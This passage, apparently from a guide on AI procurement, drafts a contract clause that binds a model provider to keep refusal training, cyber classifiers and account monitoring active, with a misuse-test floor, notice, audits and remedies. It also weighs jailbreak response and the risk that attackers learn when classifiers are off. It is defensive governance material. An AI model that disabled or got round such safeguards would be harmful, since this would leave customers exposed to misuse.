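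The False Claims Act applies only where federal money is involved, so Larkfield can't use it against its provider if all of Larkfield's customers are private firms. If Larkfield sells to federal agencies, the Act could apply to Larkfield itself. Suppose Larkfield saw in its log that flags had stopped, and the provider failed to explain why. If Larkfield then told an agency that every response came from a service with cyber safeguards, a prosecutor could call that reckless disregard, even though Larkfield had only repeated its provider's words.

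### A clause for the code-review assistant

Larkfield could propose the following clause to its provider and cloud platform. A lawyer would need to adapt it to the governing law, and the numbers are negotiable.

1. **Safeguards.** "For every request from Larkfield's project, the Provider will keep in operation the refusal training in the Corvus 2 snapshot of 15 June 2026, cyber classifiers that read all requests and answers, and account monitoring. The project has the standard access level, with no exemption from a cyber block. After a cyber flag, Corvus 1 may answer. The Platform will not bypass these safeguards."
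2. **Baseline and tolerance.** "On 1 July 2026, with all safeguards on, the service stopped 94% of the 1,000 requests in version 3 of the Provider's misuse test, sent once each. The Provider will repeat this test before each classifier release. The result must be at least 92%. If it is lower, the Provider may repeat the test once, and the release fails if both results are below 92%."
3. **Notice.** "The Provider will give ten business days' notice before it removes a safeguard or makes a change that it expects to lower the result by more than one percentage point. It may make an urgent change at once to stop an attack or restore the service. It will then notify Larkfield within 24 hours and send a test result within five business days."
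4. **Evidence.** "For each release, the Provider will send its number, date and test result. An independent assessor may inspect the configuration records and test logs in confidence once a year and after a suspected breach. The Provider will forward corrections to any test report it has relied on. Larkfield may send up to 2,000 test requests per quarter under an agreed plan. An officer of the Provider will confirm in writing every three months that this clause has been met."
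5. **Remedy.** "If the Provider or the Platform breaches this clause, Larkfield may suspend its use at once without paying minimum fees, and will receive a refund for the affected period. It may terminate if the breach continues for 15 business days. Each company's liability for its own breach is limited to three times the fees for the previous 12 months, with no limit for a statement that it knew to be false."
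6. **Priority.** "This clause prevails over all other terms, including later online updates."

The tolerance allows for chance. If the service still stopped 94% of such requests on average, and the 1,000 results were independent, it would score below 92% in fewer than one test in 200, and two low results in a row would be extremely rare. If the true rate had fallen to 90%, the service would fail both tests about 96% of the time. The second test therefore makes a false accusation against the provider less likely without making a real decline much harder to detect.

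The permission to test protects Larkfield from a claim that its tests broke the contract. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing safety measures or trying to discover the underlying components of its services. A customer that breaks those rules loses the agreement's protection against claims for indirect damages.

Larkfield also needs permission to share the evidence. OpenAI gives customers its latest audit reports on request, once a year, but treats them as confidential. Larkfield could read such a report but not be allowed to show it to the customer who asked about safeguards. It should ask for a short summary that it may pass on.

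### The provider's objections

The clause allows a provider to respond to a new jailbreak without waiting ten days, which addresses what will be the provider's most serious objection. The provider can tighten a classifier without advance notice if the new release passes the test, and if the test would take too long, the exception for urgent changes applies. Similarly, AWS can skip its 12 months' notice for discontinued functions in an emergency, but must still give as much warning as is reasonably practicable.

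An urgent change that weakens protection is a harder case. Suppose a faulty classifier release blocks every code review, and the provider switches the classifier off for six hours to repair it. Waiting to give advance notice would have kept thousands of honest customers offline, but during those six hours Larkfield's assistant has less protection than its attestation describes. If the provider gave notice the same day, Larkfield could switch off its exploit explanations until the repair, then review the requests from the affected period.

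A provider may also worry that attackers would learn from the notice that a classifier was off. It could send only a confidential instruction to pause high-risk features, and give the reason after the repair. If that still seemed too risky, the parties could let the provider delay the notice until it had restored the classifier, but for no more than 72 hours, the same period as in GSA's proposed clause for incidents. Larkfield could not react immediately, but it would still know which requests to review.

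Classifier thresholds and test requests are sensitive for the same reason. The clause does not require the provider to give them to Larkfield, which receives only a release number and a score. The independent assessor sees the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The debate over GSA's clause has involved a similar conflict. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) mentions a trade-secret exception to the duty to supply documentation. A broad exception could eliminate that duty, so Larkfield should let the provider keep secret how a safeguard works, but not whether it is on.

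No provider can guarantee protection against every future attack. Larkfield's clause promises a result only on a fixed test. When the provider wants to retire that test, it can run the old and new versions of the test on the same release and agree on a new floor with Larkfield. The provider may prefer a more flexible promise, such as one based on older Google Cloud terms, since replaced, which allowed changes to the security terms that did not degrade the services' overall security. That wording lacks the baseline and measure needed to settle a dispute.

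Cost is also a fair objection, since a provider with thousands of customers can't negotiate a separate test with each of them, and Larkfield spends too little to demand one. The provider could instead publish one safeguard schedule for everyone at the standard access level, test each classifier release once, and send all of these customers the same notice. Only Larkfield's account settings would need a separate check. The provider may still refuse liability of three times the annual fees, since one fault could affect every customer at once.

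In that case, Larkfield should give up the higher cap before it gives up the notice and the right to leave. Even $540,000 would cover only about a quarter of the hypothetical $2 million loss. A prompt warning could let Larkfield switch off the risky feature before an attacker used it.
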